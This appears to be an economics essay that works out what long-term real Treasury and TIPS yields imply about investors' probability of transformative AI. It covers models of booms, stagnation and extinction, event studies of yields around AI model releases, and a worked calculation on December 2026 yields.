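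The first step relies on the judgment of the companies' managers. Wachter and Wachter concede that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each firm invests as if it will win. Even if the managers are right, bond investors may not agree with them.

The third step is a little circular for our purpose, because the boom probability depends on the yield we want to interpret. The 8% return is a thirty-year TIPS yield of 2.7% plus an assumed premium of 5 points for holding shares, and each extra point of yield adds about 0.6 points to the yearly chance of a boom. The step also assumes that all of the expected dividend growth comes from AI. If 2.5 points of it were ordinary growth, the chance of a boom would be about 2.7% a year instead of 4%.

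### Running their model backwards

Wachter and Wachter set the EIS to 1 and vary risk aversion from 1 to 6. The table shows the safe interest rate in their model without booms and with a 4% yearly chance of one, in the limiting case where AI makes up nearly the whole economy. The last two columns show how high the chance of a boom would have to be to raise the rate by half a percentage point.

| Risk aversion | Rate without booms | Rate with a 4% chance | Yearly chance implied by a half-point rise | Chance of at least one boom in 30 years |
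|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.0% | 27% |
| 2 | 3.77% | 4.79% | 2.0% | 45% |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 3.8% | 68% |
| 4 | 3.47% | 3.75% | 7.0% | 89% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 22% | over 99% |

The same excess yield of half a percentage point is consistent with a one-in-four or a two-in-three chance of a boom within thirty years, depending on whether risk aversion is 1 or 3. We can't tell which probability is right from the yield alone.

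A simple approximation shows where the pattern comes from. Let d be the worth of a dollar after a boom, with an EIS of 1, which is 0.52 in this limiting case. For a small yearly chance p,

rise in the rate ≈ p × (1 − d) × d^(a − 1)

Each extra unit of risk aversion roughly halves the rise in the interest rate, multiplying it by 0.52. A very risk-averse person judges the future mainly by how it might go wrong. A small chance of a windfall barely changes their certainty equivalent, so they see little reason to save less. A bond also appeals to them because it pays in full if the boom never comes, which is the outcome that would disappoint them.

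The approximation has an odd consequence for explosive growth. As a boom gets larger, d shrinks towards zero, and if risk aversion is above 1, so does the rise in the rate. A 4% yearly chance of a boom that makes everyone ten times richer raises the rate by 3.7 points at a risk aversion of 1, but by only 0.04 points at 3. There are signs of this in the published table, where, at a risk aversion of 6, a smaller boom in an economy where AI stays at 39% of output raises the rate by 0.26 points, but the full boom in the limiting case raises it by only 0.08.

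If investors have an EIS of 1 and a risk aversion of 3, bond yields respond almost entirely to the risk of extinction and barely to the prospect of explosive growth. A half-point excess yield would then mean a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction. If transformative AI causes extinction in 15% of cases, its arrival rate must be 3.3% a year, which implies a 64% chance that it arrives within thirty years. For the same excess yield, the inversion formula with m = 0.1 gives a thirty-year chance of 15%.

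The formula misses this because it assumes that a dollar in a world without AI is worth the same whether or not people had hoped for AI. With recursive preferences, that dollar is worth more if they had hoped for AI and missed out.

This happens because recursive preferences separate the two attitudes, not because risk aversion is high. With ordinary preferences, a risk aversion of 3 implies an EIS of one third, and the 4% chance of a boom in the table would raise the rate by 3.5 points instead of 0.53. It is hard to say which preferences describe bond investors better. Recursive preferences match the usual level of interest rates more closely, but nobody has tested them on anything like a tenfold boom. Wachter and Wachter say that economists don't understand well how risks affect interest rates.

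They also point out that a boom would make the US government safer to lend to. If AI raised annual growth by two percentage points, government debt thirty years from now would be about 65% of GDP instead of 120%. Investors would then want less compensation for the risk of default, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in the safe rate. If AI raised the safe rate by 0.8 points and lower default risk offset 0.3 of them, the lowest probability that fits the thirty-year yield would be 14% instead of 21%.

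### Stagnation

A chance that growth stops lowers long-term real rates, which can hide the effect of a chance that growth explodes. If growth falls to zero at some point in the next thirty years, people end up poorer than they expected, so the dollar from the bond is worth more to them. With ordinary growth of 1.8%, an EIS of 1 and a stop that is equally likely in any year, that dollar is worth 1.33 times as much on average as it would be if growth had continued.

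To include futures like this, let S be their probability and n the relative value of a dollar in them. The inversion formula becomes

P = (1 − exp(−excess yield × T) + S × (n − 1)) ÷ (1 − m)

If the excess yield is zero, the original formula gives a P of zero. But investors could assign a 20% chance to stagnation and a 7% chance to transformative AI, and the effects on yields would cancel. With the same chance of stagnation, the chance of transformative AI could be 17% at an EIS of 0.5 or about 4% at an EIS of 2.

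Chow and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a spreadsheet that lets users add a yearly chance that growth permanently drops to zero. With Cotra's dates and a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, which they considered unrealistically high, the modeled thirty-year yield still rose by 2.1 percentage points, compared with about three without stagnation.

A hand calculation comes close, at 2.2 points, if stagnation rules out transformative AI afterwards. The chance of AI within thirty years is then 57%, while the original formula with m at 0.1 gives 53%, so ignoring stagnation lowers the estimate only slightly. The test is a fair defence of their claim that investors were rejecting Cotra's dates. It is less reassuring for telling a 5% chance from a 12% one, because ignoring stagnation can miss a large part of a small probability.

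When a reader of the post pressed the economists on this, one of them agreed that interest rates were consistent with investors giving some probability to transformative AI and some, possibly smaller, probability to "a second dark age". But the economist thought a dark age unlikely and asked what would cause it, perhaps ideas suddenly becoming much harder to find or birth rates falling faster than expected.

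The reader replied that many people take stagnation more seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill puts its probability at 35% in *What We Owe the Future*. The forecasting group Samotsvety thought that was too high but still gave it 5%. At an EIS of 1, a 5% chance of stagnation would lower the AI probability inferred from interest rates by about two percentage points, and a 35% chance would lower it by about 13. However, neither MacAskill nor Samotsvety gave a date, and stagnation that starts after a bond matures doesn't affect its price.

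Stagnation matters less if the no-AI yield comes from a past date. The yield investors accepted at the end of 2022 already reflected some chance of stagnation. Only bad futures that have become more likely since then belong in S, most obviously those that AI itself could cause.

If AI explains the whole rise in yields since 2022, the implied probability of explosive growth or extinction is 46% at an EIS of 1. It rises to 57% if investors have also come to see a 10% chance that AI will leave them half as rich as they would otherwise have been. At an EIS of 0.5, adding this risk raises the probability from 43% to 74%.

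### Ordinary disasters and extinction

The 2023 argument treats extinction risk as a reason for yields to rise, but economists usually find that disaster risk lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish the two risks by whether people survive to spend the money. After a war or a depression, bonds still pay and their owners badly need the money, so the risk of such a disaster makes people want bonds more, which lowers yields.

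Wachter and Wachter's model includes ordinary disasters, with a 3.6% chance each year that consumption falls by 14%. At a risk aversion of 1, these lower the safe rate by 0.6 percentage points. The same yearly chance of extinction would raise it by 3.7 points.

With an EIS of 1, a dollar is worth twice as much if a catastrophe halves people's consumption, and ten times as much if it cuts consumption to a tenth. Its value keeps rising as the catastrophe gets worse, but drops abruptly to zero if nobody survives. (This assumes that the government keeps paying its debts, which seems doubtful after the worst catastrophes.) An investor who fears AI will kill most people could therefore push yields in the opposite direction from one who fears it will kill everyone.

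There is little evidence on how people respond to such dangers. In a few studies that Chow and colleagues considered too limited to rely on, people during the Cold War who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, as if they expected not to survive it.

AI could also be a disaster for most people while the economy booms. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this case. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and the tests, and AI agents wrote nearly everything after the preface. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household can't buy.

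The household therefore buys publicly traded AI stocks as partial insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI stocks trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because the household can't benefit from the insurance in those cases.

We can work out what the household in Chen's model would pay for a bond, which Chen doesn't price. The household's risk aversion is 4, so a dollar after the singularity is worth 0.75^(−4), or 3.2 times as much as it would have been. A 1% yearly chance of a singularity that everyone survives would lower the safe rate by about 2.1 points. A bond would still be a valuable hedge, though a weaker one than AI stocks, whose dividends more than triple in the singularity.

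These numbers are rough at best. With no chance of a singularity, the model's safe rate is almost 13%, another case of the risk-free rate puzzle. The result also depends on the losing households setting bond prices. Much of the effect comes from the high risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, the same singularity would lower the rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

The direction of the effect is more robust than its size. At a risk aversion of 4, AI of this kind would raise yields only if more than 68% of singularities killed everyone. At a risk aversion of 1, the threshold is 25%. The 15% chance of extinction in the 2023 calibration is below both thresholds, so in a world like Chen's, yields would fall as investors became more confident that transformative AI was coming.

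## Test the model against how yields react to AI news

The implied probability depends on a no-AI yield that nobody can observe, but economists can avoid much of this problem by studying changes in yields instead of their level. The no-AI yield was probably about the same three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT as on the day of the release, so it roughly cancels out when they compare the two dates. The change in the observed yield then reflects what investors learned about AI, plus any other news that came out at the same time.

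For small changes, the inversion formula becomes

change in P = T × change in yield × exp(−excess yield × T) ÷ (1 − m)

The no-AI yield still affects the excess yield on the right-hand side, but only scales the answer. Suppose a thirty-year yield rises by 0.1 percentage points and m is 0.1. The probability of transformative AI rises by 3.3 points if the excess yield started at zero, and by 2.0 points if it started at 1.77 points, the whole rise since 2022. Those starting points correspond to probabilities of 0% and 46%, so even a large disagreement about the level of the probability leads to only a small disagreement about how much it changed.

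We can't infer the probability of transformative AI from changes in yields alone, but we can use them to test the theory. If the standard model is right, news that AI is progressing faster than expected should raise long-term real yields, whether it makes investors more hopeful or more afraid.

The test needs many pieces of AI news, because yields also move for other reasons. Suppose ordinary news typically pushes the yield 0.3 points up or down over a few weeks. An AI effect of 0.1 points would be too small to detect in one such window, but averaging thirty separate windows would cut the noise in the average to about 0.05 points.

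### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi ran this test on US bonds. They collected the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major new versions of their flagship models, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They chose these four companies because their models were most often near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day, so there are thirty dates. For yields, they used the Federal Reserve staff's zero-coupon estimates for TIPS and ordinary Treasuries.

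Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The drop began ten to fifteen trading days before the release and lasted at least six weeks after it.

The windows overlap a lot. With thirty trading days on either side of each release, they add up to about 1,800 trading days in a period that had only about 800, and sixteen of the thirty release dates are in 2025. The main analysis therefore treats each day's change in yield as the sum of effects from every release whose window includes that day, rather than taking simple averages. A day ten days after one release and five days before another gets a contribution from both. Adding up the contributions over the window gives the total effect of a typical release.

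To test whether chance could produce falls this large, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. This assumes that release dates within a year are as good as random, which would be wrong if one lab hurried out a model in response to another's. So they also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the real dates and slides the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test doesn't depend on how the labs time their releases, but it needs many months of later data, so they had to leave out everything after 7 July 2025.

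They also sorted the releases by whether the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, moved earlier or later around each release. The forecast is for when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, handle general robotics tasks and do well on tests of knowledge. It moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for the other 13. The table shows the chance of yield changes at least as extreme as those observed if release dates had nothing to do with yields, after a correction for the number of bonds tested.

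| Releases | Placebo dates, 15 days either side | Placebo dates, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 faster | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 slower | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Yields fell around the releases that made forecasters expect advanced AI sooner, and didn't move unusually around the others. In the shorter windows, the ten-year TIPS yield also tended to fall most around the releases that brought the forecast forward most, with a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. In the longer windows the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

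This is the opposite of what the standard model predicts.

### How solid the result is

Andrews and Farboodi tested the result by dropping every possible set of one, two or three releases, partly because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which moved bond markets on its own. Yields still fell around the faster releases each time, though leaving out some pairs and triples made the fall statistically insignificant. At longer maturities, the result also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions or big technology conferences. Yields fell around faster releases in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, but around slower releases they rose in some periods and fell in others.

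These checks make it unlikely that one or two odd events explain the pattern. I would worry more about the overlap.

The regression works only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. By 2025, a typical day fell within about four release windows at once. The fall in yields is clearest with a window of fifteen days either side of a release, and it fades with a longer window or a more cautious test.

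It is also odd that yields fall on good news for AI progress but don't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't really bad. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and by 0.5 even around the slower ones. That evidence comes almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has been above 95% since the autumn of 2023 and has had little room to move.

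Releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger challenge. The four labs in the main sample don't release the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of their flagship models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, for a total of 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Thirty-year TIPS yields fell by 0.07 to 0.10 points around closed releases and rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points around open ones. Pooling all the releases gives an effect close to zero.

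The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain half of this finding. For TIPS, chance alone would produce a rise that large 8% to 19% of the time, but would produce the gap between open and closed releases at most 4% of the time. Björkegren checked whether other differences between the models, such as their quality, their distance from the frontier or whether a Chinese lab made them, explained the gap, and none did. The direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved didn't explain it either, which is hard to reconcile with the split between faster and slower releases. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the evidence was weaker.

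If we apply the formula to the TIPS changes, with m at 0.1 and an excess yield of 1.77 points, a closed release lowers the thirty-year probability of transformative AI by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points and an open release raises it by about as much. Investors seem unlikely to believe this, since both kinds of model use much the same technology.

### From lower yields to changed beliefs

In the standard model, long-term yields fall when investors expect less growth, think an extreme outcome less likely, or become more uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates to tell uncertainty apart from the other two. In a simplified version of their model, the forward rate on a loan that starts in ten years is

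forward rate = ρ + h + g ÷ σ − years × Var ÷ (2σ²)

Here h is the yearly chance of an outcome that makes money useless, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Var measures how unsure investors are about the long-run growth rate g, and "years" is the length of the loan. More uncertainty would lower rates on long loans more than on short ones, while a change in h or g would shift all rates equally.

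They compared the change in these rates around releases with the change over all other windows, for loans of one to ten years. The rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points whatever the length of the loan, a larger fall than in almost 99% of the placebo draws. That leaves h, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, and g, expected yearly growth, to explain the fall. Each release lowered either h by 0.098 points or, with an EIS of 0.5, g by 0.049 points, or both by less.

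If humanity dies out, ordinary Treasuries and inflation-indexed ones (TIPS) are equally worthless, so a change in the probability of extinction should move both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS at maturities of nine years and more. A lower chance of an extreme outcome therefore can't be the whole explanation. Investors may also have lowered their forecasts of inflation.

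Over thirty releases, the changes add up to 1.47 points of yearly growth, or a 2.93-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. That chance must therefore have been at least 2.93% before ChatGPT came out, which compounds to 45% over years eleven to thirty.

Yields in 2022 make such a starting point very hard to believe. The real yield curve was flat at about 1.6% at the end of that year, so the forward rate for years ten to thirty was also about 1.6%. Subtracting the compensation for a 2.93% yearly chance of transformative AI leaves a no-AI forward rate of −1.4%. At that rate, lenders who gave transformative AI no chance would have accepted 76 cents in 2052, after inflation, for every dollar they lent in 2032. Even in the pandemic, the monthly average of the thirty-year TIPS yield never fell below −0.44%.

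This explanation looks even stranger given that the forward rate had reached 3.59% by 2 December 2026. If investors had given up on transformative AI by then, the no-AI forward rate would need to have risen by five percentage points in four years. Attributing the falls in yields to lower growth expectations doesn't solve the problem, because yields would still have to fall by the same 2.93 percentage points.

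Adding up the releases is probably the mistake. Investors who update their beliefs sensibly shouldn't be surprised in the same direction thirty times, because after the first few they would expect it. Their beliefs may have drifted back between releases, as labs and others kept producing AI news. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* gives some idea of how much rates move on other days. The five-year real interest rate starting five years ahead fell by about one percentage point in total on 43 days when labs released models, but rose by about two points on all the other days since January 2023.

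This also weakens the case that AI caused the rise in yields since 2022. Some of the news on those other days was surely about AI, but the clearest AI news we can date pushed yields down.

### Why good news for AI might lower yields

The readings above assume that an extra dollar is worth much less after transformative AI arrives. Several economists have proposed that it isn't worth much less, or that AI changes the bond itself. Ordinary precautionary saving and the hedging motive in Chen's model would also push yields down.

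**The gains go to people who own risky assets.** Maresca's 2026 model, described on Marginal Revolution, works this way. In it, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, and people who live on wages put more savings into safe bonds "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (the paper, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*).

For these savers m is above 1. If m is 2, a 0.1-point fall in the thirty-year yield means the probability of transformative AI has risen by about three percentage points. When m is above 1, yields put almost no upper limit on the probability investors could assign to transformative AI. With m at 1.5, a 75% chance would require a no-AI yield of about 4.4%. That is high, but much closer to ordinary experience than the −0.4% required with m at 0.1.

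Even this explanation doesn't easily account for the total fall. If forward rates for years ten to thirty really fell by 2.93 points, the price of a dollar payable in thirty years rose by 80%. With m at 2, investors' probability of transformative AI would have had to rise from zero to 80% in three years. Share prices don't offer much support either. If AI news moved wealth towards shareholders, we might expect share prices to jump around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly behaved as they did around placebo dates. The gains could still be going to the owners of private AI companies.

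Caballero (2026) observes in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that people save a larger share of their income as they get richer. If most of the gains from AI go to people who are already rich, total saving rises and the return that savers require falls. These savers don't spend much more after a boom, so a dollar keeps more of its value to them and m moves towards 1. Their extra saving also lowers yields immediately, so a no-AI yield taken from 2022 would be too high. Lowering it by 0.1 percentage points would raise the implied probability by about two percentage points.

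But in the current version of the paper, Caballero argues that optimism about AI first raises the real rate, because the owners of capital have to postpone consumption to pay for new investment. The real rate is lower only once the economy has built up much more capital. If so, good news should raise short-term real yields and lower distant ones. Around the faster releases, however, TIPS yields fell at every maturity, and most at the shortest.

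**Government debt becomes safer.** The economists Kung, Lustig and Paron make this case in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a newsletter post from April 2026. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, since most of its spending doesn't depend on growth. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity grew 0.1 points more slowly each year for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. The three economists calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt and, if investors fully priced this in, lower nominal yields by about 0.7 points. (Elsewhere the post puts the fall at 1.01 points.)

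This explanation is attractive partly because it needs only small changes in beliefs. Just 0.014 points of extra growth would lower yields by 0.1 points. Thirty such falls would require about 0.4 points of extra growth, which is far easier to believe than a 2.93-point drop in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. However, the post attributes about 40% of the fall to lower expected inflation, which shouldn't affect TIPS. The explanation also depends on Congress not giving the windfall away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

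As in Wachter and Wachter's model, safer debt lowers the bond's yield without changing m, so the yield understates how much investors expect from AI. As with extra saving, correcting for each 0.1 points of this effect adds about two percentage points to the implied probability.

Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. If AI news made US debt safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the faster releases. Apart from some movement early in the window, the price of five-year swaps moved much as it did around the placebo dates. Five-year swaps may miss a change in public finances that takes decades, but five-year bond yields also fell around the faster releases. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around those releases if only Treasuries had become safer, but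 it narrowed slightly, and it widened around the slower ones.

This evidence counts against a lower risk of outright default, but less against the rest of the argument. Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute much of the predicted fall to a smaller term premium, which default swaps don't measure. Using a Federal Reserve staff model, PIMCO estimates that lower term premiums account for about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases.

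### Why growth might not move yields at all

If either of two other objections is right, bond yields would be insensitive to a boom. The first is that a boom might keep bringing new things to buy, because economic growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues. In the extreme case that Chow and colleagues describe, m is 1 after a boom and 0 after extinction.

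If 15% of arrivals end in extinction, the average m is 0.85. Even if investors were certain that transformative AI would arrive within thirty years, the thirty-year yield would rise by only 0.54 points, so AI couldn't explain most of the rise since 2022. An excess yield of 0.5 points would imply a 93% probability of arrival within thirty years, and an excess of 0.1 points would imply 20%.

This doesn't explain why yields fell around model releases. If booms have no effect on yields, the falls must have another cause, such as investors thinking extinction less likely each time a lab releases a better model.

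The second objection is that people care about how their spending compares with everyone else's. This would break the link between growth and yields only in a fairly pure case. Suppose a person with an EIS of 1 cares about how far their spending exceeds 90% of the average. When everyone's spending doubles, that gap doubles too, so an extra dollar is worth half as much, just as it would be without the comparison.

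Other versions of the idea have a larger effect. Suppose 30% of a dollar's value today comes from status, and a boom doesn't reduce that part. With extinction in 15% of cases, m rises from 0.1 to about 0.33. If AI explains the whole rise in yields since 2022, the implied probability rises from 46% to 61%.

### A race that would raise yields further

Maresca's 2025 model, in which households race to own capital before AI replaces human workers, predicts the opposite. Capital gives its owner a normal return and a claim on future AI labour, while a bond gives only interest. Nobody will lend unless the interest makes up for the lost claim, so bond yields rise well above the return on capital.

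The effect is largest at short maturities. If households receive AI labour in proportion to their wealth, the one-year real rate is 9.85% with Cotra's dates and 16.34% with dates based on Metaculus forecasts. Without the race for capital, the rate is about 3% with either set of dates. Putting the first two rates into the formula with m = 0 gives a 6% or 12% chance that AI arrives within a year, compared with about 0.2% without the race. If investors were racing for capital, the yields of late 2026 would therefore point to a very small probability.

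Bond prices show little sign of such a race. The five-year real yield was 2.70% on 2 December. The race should have pushed short-term TIPS yields up around the faster releases, but they fell most around those releases. Blockworks reports that Maresca thinks the 2025 and 2026 papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", from rates of 16% to rates near zero.

The distribution of the gains might also explain why yields move in opposite directions around open and closed releases. A closed model mostly benefits the company that owns it, which is close to the situation in Maresca's 2026 paper. An open model lets many firms build on it, and Björkegren suggests they might borrow and invest more as a result, which would raise yields. If that is right, yields rise around open releases because firms want to borrow, and the increase isn't evidence that investors think explosive growth or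 extinction has become more likely.

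## Run the whole calculation on late-2026 yields

The standard model doesn't predict the fall in yields around AI releases, so a probability worked out from it is only as good as its assumption that an extra dollar is worth less after transformative AI arrives. Suppose that assumption holds, and take the yields of 2 December 2026. (All yields are continuously compounded unless labelled as par yields.)

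### A worked inversion at ten and thirty years

1. **Look up the yields.** The Treasury's par real yields were 2.91% at ten years and 3.28% at thirty.
2. **Convert them to zero-coupon yields.** A dollar payable in December 2036 cost 74.8 cents, a yield of 2.91%. A dollar payable in December 2056 cost 36.5 cents, a yield of 3.36%.
3. **Choose the no-AI yields.** An expected short-term real rate of 1.5%, plus premiums of 0.75 points at ten years and 1 point at thirty, gives 2.25% and 2.5%. Attributing half of the rise since the end of 2022 to AI gives almost the same figures.
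4. **Subtract.** The excess yield is 0.66 points at ten years and 0.86 points at thirty.
5. **Turn the excess yield into a price ratio.** The ratio is exp(−0.0066 × 10), or 0.937, for the ten-year bond and exp(−0.0086 × 30), or 0.772, for the thirty-year bond. Investors pay 6% and 23% less than they would if they gave AI no chance.
6. **Choose m.** With the 2023 inputs and arrival dates spread evenly, m is 0.28 at ten years and 0.10 at thirty.
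7. **Apply the formula.** The probability of transformative AI is (1 − 0.937) ÷ (1 − 0.28), or 9%, by the end of 2036, and (1 − 0.772) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or 25%, by the end of 2056.
8. **Check the timing.** A 9% chance over ten years is an arrival rate of about 0.9% a year. Getting from 9% to 25% over the next twenty years takes about 1.0% a year. The two rates nearly match, so spreading the arrival dates evenly in step 6 was reasonable. If they had differed a lot, we would recalculate m and repeat step 7.

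The same steps with the seventeen-year yield of 3.09% give a 15% chance by the end of 2043.

The probabilities depend far more on step 3 than on the other steps. If both no-AI yields were half a point lower, the probabilities would be 15% by 2036 and 37% by 2056. If both were half a point higher, they would be 2% and 11%.

The date affects the result nearly as much. On 4 August, the same no-AI yields would have given a 2% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and 18% by 2056. Between August and December, either investors came to see transformative AI within ten years as four times as likely, or the no-AI yield rose.

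The second explanation fits the news better. The gap between ordinary and inflation-indexed ten-year yields narrowed from 2.36 to 2.15 percentage points in November, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Inflation-linked bonds around the world did worse than ordinary ones by the widest monthly margin since December 2022. The report cites cheaper oil, central banks keen to raise rates, and a fall in AI shares that made investors worry about slower spending on computing. It would be odd for growing confidence in AI to raise real yields in a month when AI shares fell. The two-year Treasury yield also rose, from 4.69% to 4.86% in the week to early December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), which suggests investors were revising their forecasts of Federal Reserve policy.

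### Other no-AI yields and other values of m

Anyone who prefers different inputs can read the answer from this table, which keeps the yields of 2 December.

| No-AI yield | 30 years, m = 0 | 30 years, m = 0.25 | 30 years, m = 0.5 | 10 years, m = 0 | 10 years, m = 0.25 | 10 years, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 85% | over 100% | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| 1% | 51% | 68% | over 100% | 17% | 23% | 35% |
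| 2% | 34% | 45% | 67% | 9% | 12% | 17% |
| 2.8% | 16% | 21% | 31% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

At thirty years, explosive growth with an EIS of 2 produces an m slightly below 0.25. An m of 0.5 fits a milder boom of 5% to 7% growth a year with an EIS of 1. At ten years, the m = 0 column understates the probability unless AI is fatal.

With a round yield of 3.0% and m at 0, a no-AI yield of 1% gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.02 × 30), or 45%, by year thirty, and a no-AI yield of 2.8% gives 6%. The actual thirty-year yield was close to 3.0% for part of the year. The Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at 2.973% on 20 August, the highest yield at an auction of such bonds since October 2001, as Enna (2026) reports in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*. The yield was still about 2.95% on 24 September, according to Kotok (2026) in *The Scott Bessent Trade*.

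### How high the probability could be

The lowest no-AI yield that seems believable gives a ceiling on the probability of transformative AI. If that yield is 0%, m is 0 and the observed yield is 3.0%, the probability is 59% by year thirty and 26% by year ten. With the observed yields of 2 December, these become 64% and 25%.

With the more realistic m values of 0.10 and 0.28, these ceilings rise to 71% and 35%.

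A negative no-AI yield raises the ceilings further. The thirty-year real yield had a negative monthly average in 21 of the 24 months from April 2020 to March 2022. Using the lowest of those averages, −0.44%, as the no-AI yield raises the thirty-year ceiling to 76%. The ten-year real yield was below −1% as late as March 2022, and a no-AI yield of −1% raises the ten-year ceiling to 45%.

Chow and colleagues note in their post that Britain sold a fifty-year index-linked bond at an even lower yield, −2.4%, in autumn 2021. If the no-AI yield in the United States were that low, the thirty-year ceiling would be just over 90%. But the British yield is lower than an equivalent American yield would be because of the price index Britain uses.

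A pandemic-era yield is hard to defend as normal for late 2026, because the Fed was holding short-term rates near zero and buying bonds on a huge scale during the pandemic, and investors now expect it to tighten. A higher m is easier to defend. If the no-AI yield is 0%, the thirty-year ceiling disappears once m passes 0.36, because even certainty about transformative AI would raise the yield by less than the 3.36 points to be explained. The ten-year ceiling remains until m reaches 0.75, but m is also higher over ten years. If AI brought 5% growth, the ten-year m would be about 0.72 and the ceiling would be 90%.

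### Why yields don't rule out zero

The lowest probability depends on the highest plausible no-AI yield, which past yields do little to limit. The thirty-year TIPS yield reached 4.40% in January 2000, according to Trading Economics' *United States 30 Year TIPS Yield* (2026). TIPS were new and hard to trade then, and investors were excited about the internet but weren't pricing in transformative AI. A no-AI yield of 3.36% today would therefore have a precedent, and it would imply a probability of zero.

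Besides inflation and heavy borrowing, weak demand for long bonds may have raised yields this year. The ordinary thirty-year Treasury yield passed 5.61% in late September, its highest since 2002. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) quoted a strategist at the bank CIBC as saying that the large buyers who usually step in when long bonds look cheap had been absent for more than a month.

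Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* points to a jump in TIPS yields after the US tariff announcement of April 2025. The monthly average thirty-year yield rose 0.27 percentage points between March and May 2025. In the worked example, a rise of that size adds about seven percentage points to the thirty-year probability.

### When a 5% to 20% chance would show

If investors give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within thirty years and m is 0.1, that adds 0.66 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. To detect the effect, we would have to estimate the no-AI yield with an error well below that.

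How far below depends on how sure we want to be. Suppose our estimate of the no-AI yield turns out to equal the observed yield exactly, so that AI appears to add nothing. If errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with a standard error of s, this result favours "no chance" over a rival belief by a factor of

exp(a² ÷ (2 × s²))

where a is the amount the rival belief would add to the yield. For this factor to reach ten, s has to be no more than a ÷ 2.15. The table applies this to the thirty-year yield.

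| Chance within 30 years | Added yield, m = 0.1 | Largest standard error | Added yield, m = 0.5 | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 points | 0.07 | 0.08 points | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.31 points | 0.15 | 0.17 points | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.66 points | 0.31 | 0.35 points | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.99 points | 0.93 | 0.96 points | 0.45 |

Combining the natural rate and term premium estimates gave no-AI yields from 1.1% to 3.3%. If that range covered 95% of the possibilities, the standard error would be about 0.55 percentage points. The true standard error is probably larger, because the models share data and methods and could all be wrong in the same direction.

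If m is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.55, we could tell a 50% chance from zero. The Bayes factor is only about two for a 20% chance, and 1.04 for a 5% chance, which is almost no evidence.

Market noise is large enough to hide a 5% chance of transformative AI. Enna reports that thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points in August, when the Treasury said it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds. A fall of that size would lower the implied probability by about two percentage points, although the announcement was about managing the government's debt. The average yield on TIPS with more than ten years left rose from 3.18% to 3.29% between 30 November and 2 December, according to FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed (DLTIIT)* (2026). The same rise in the thirty-year yield would add almost three percentage points to the implied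 probability in two trading days.

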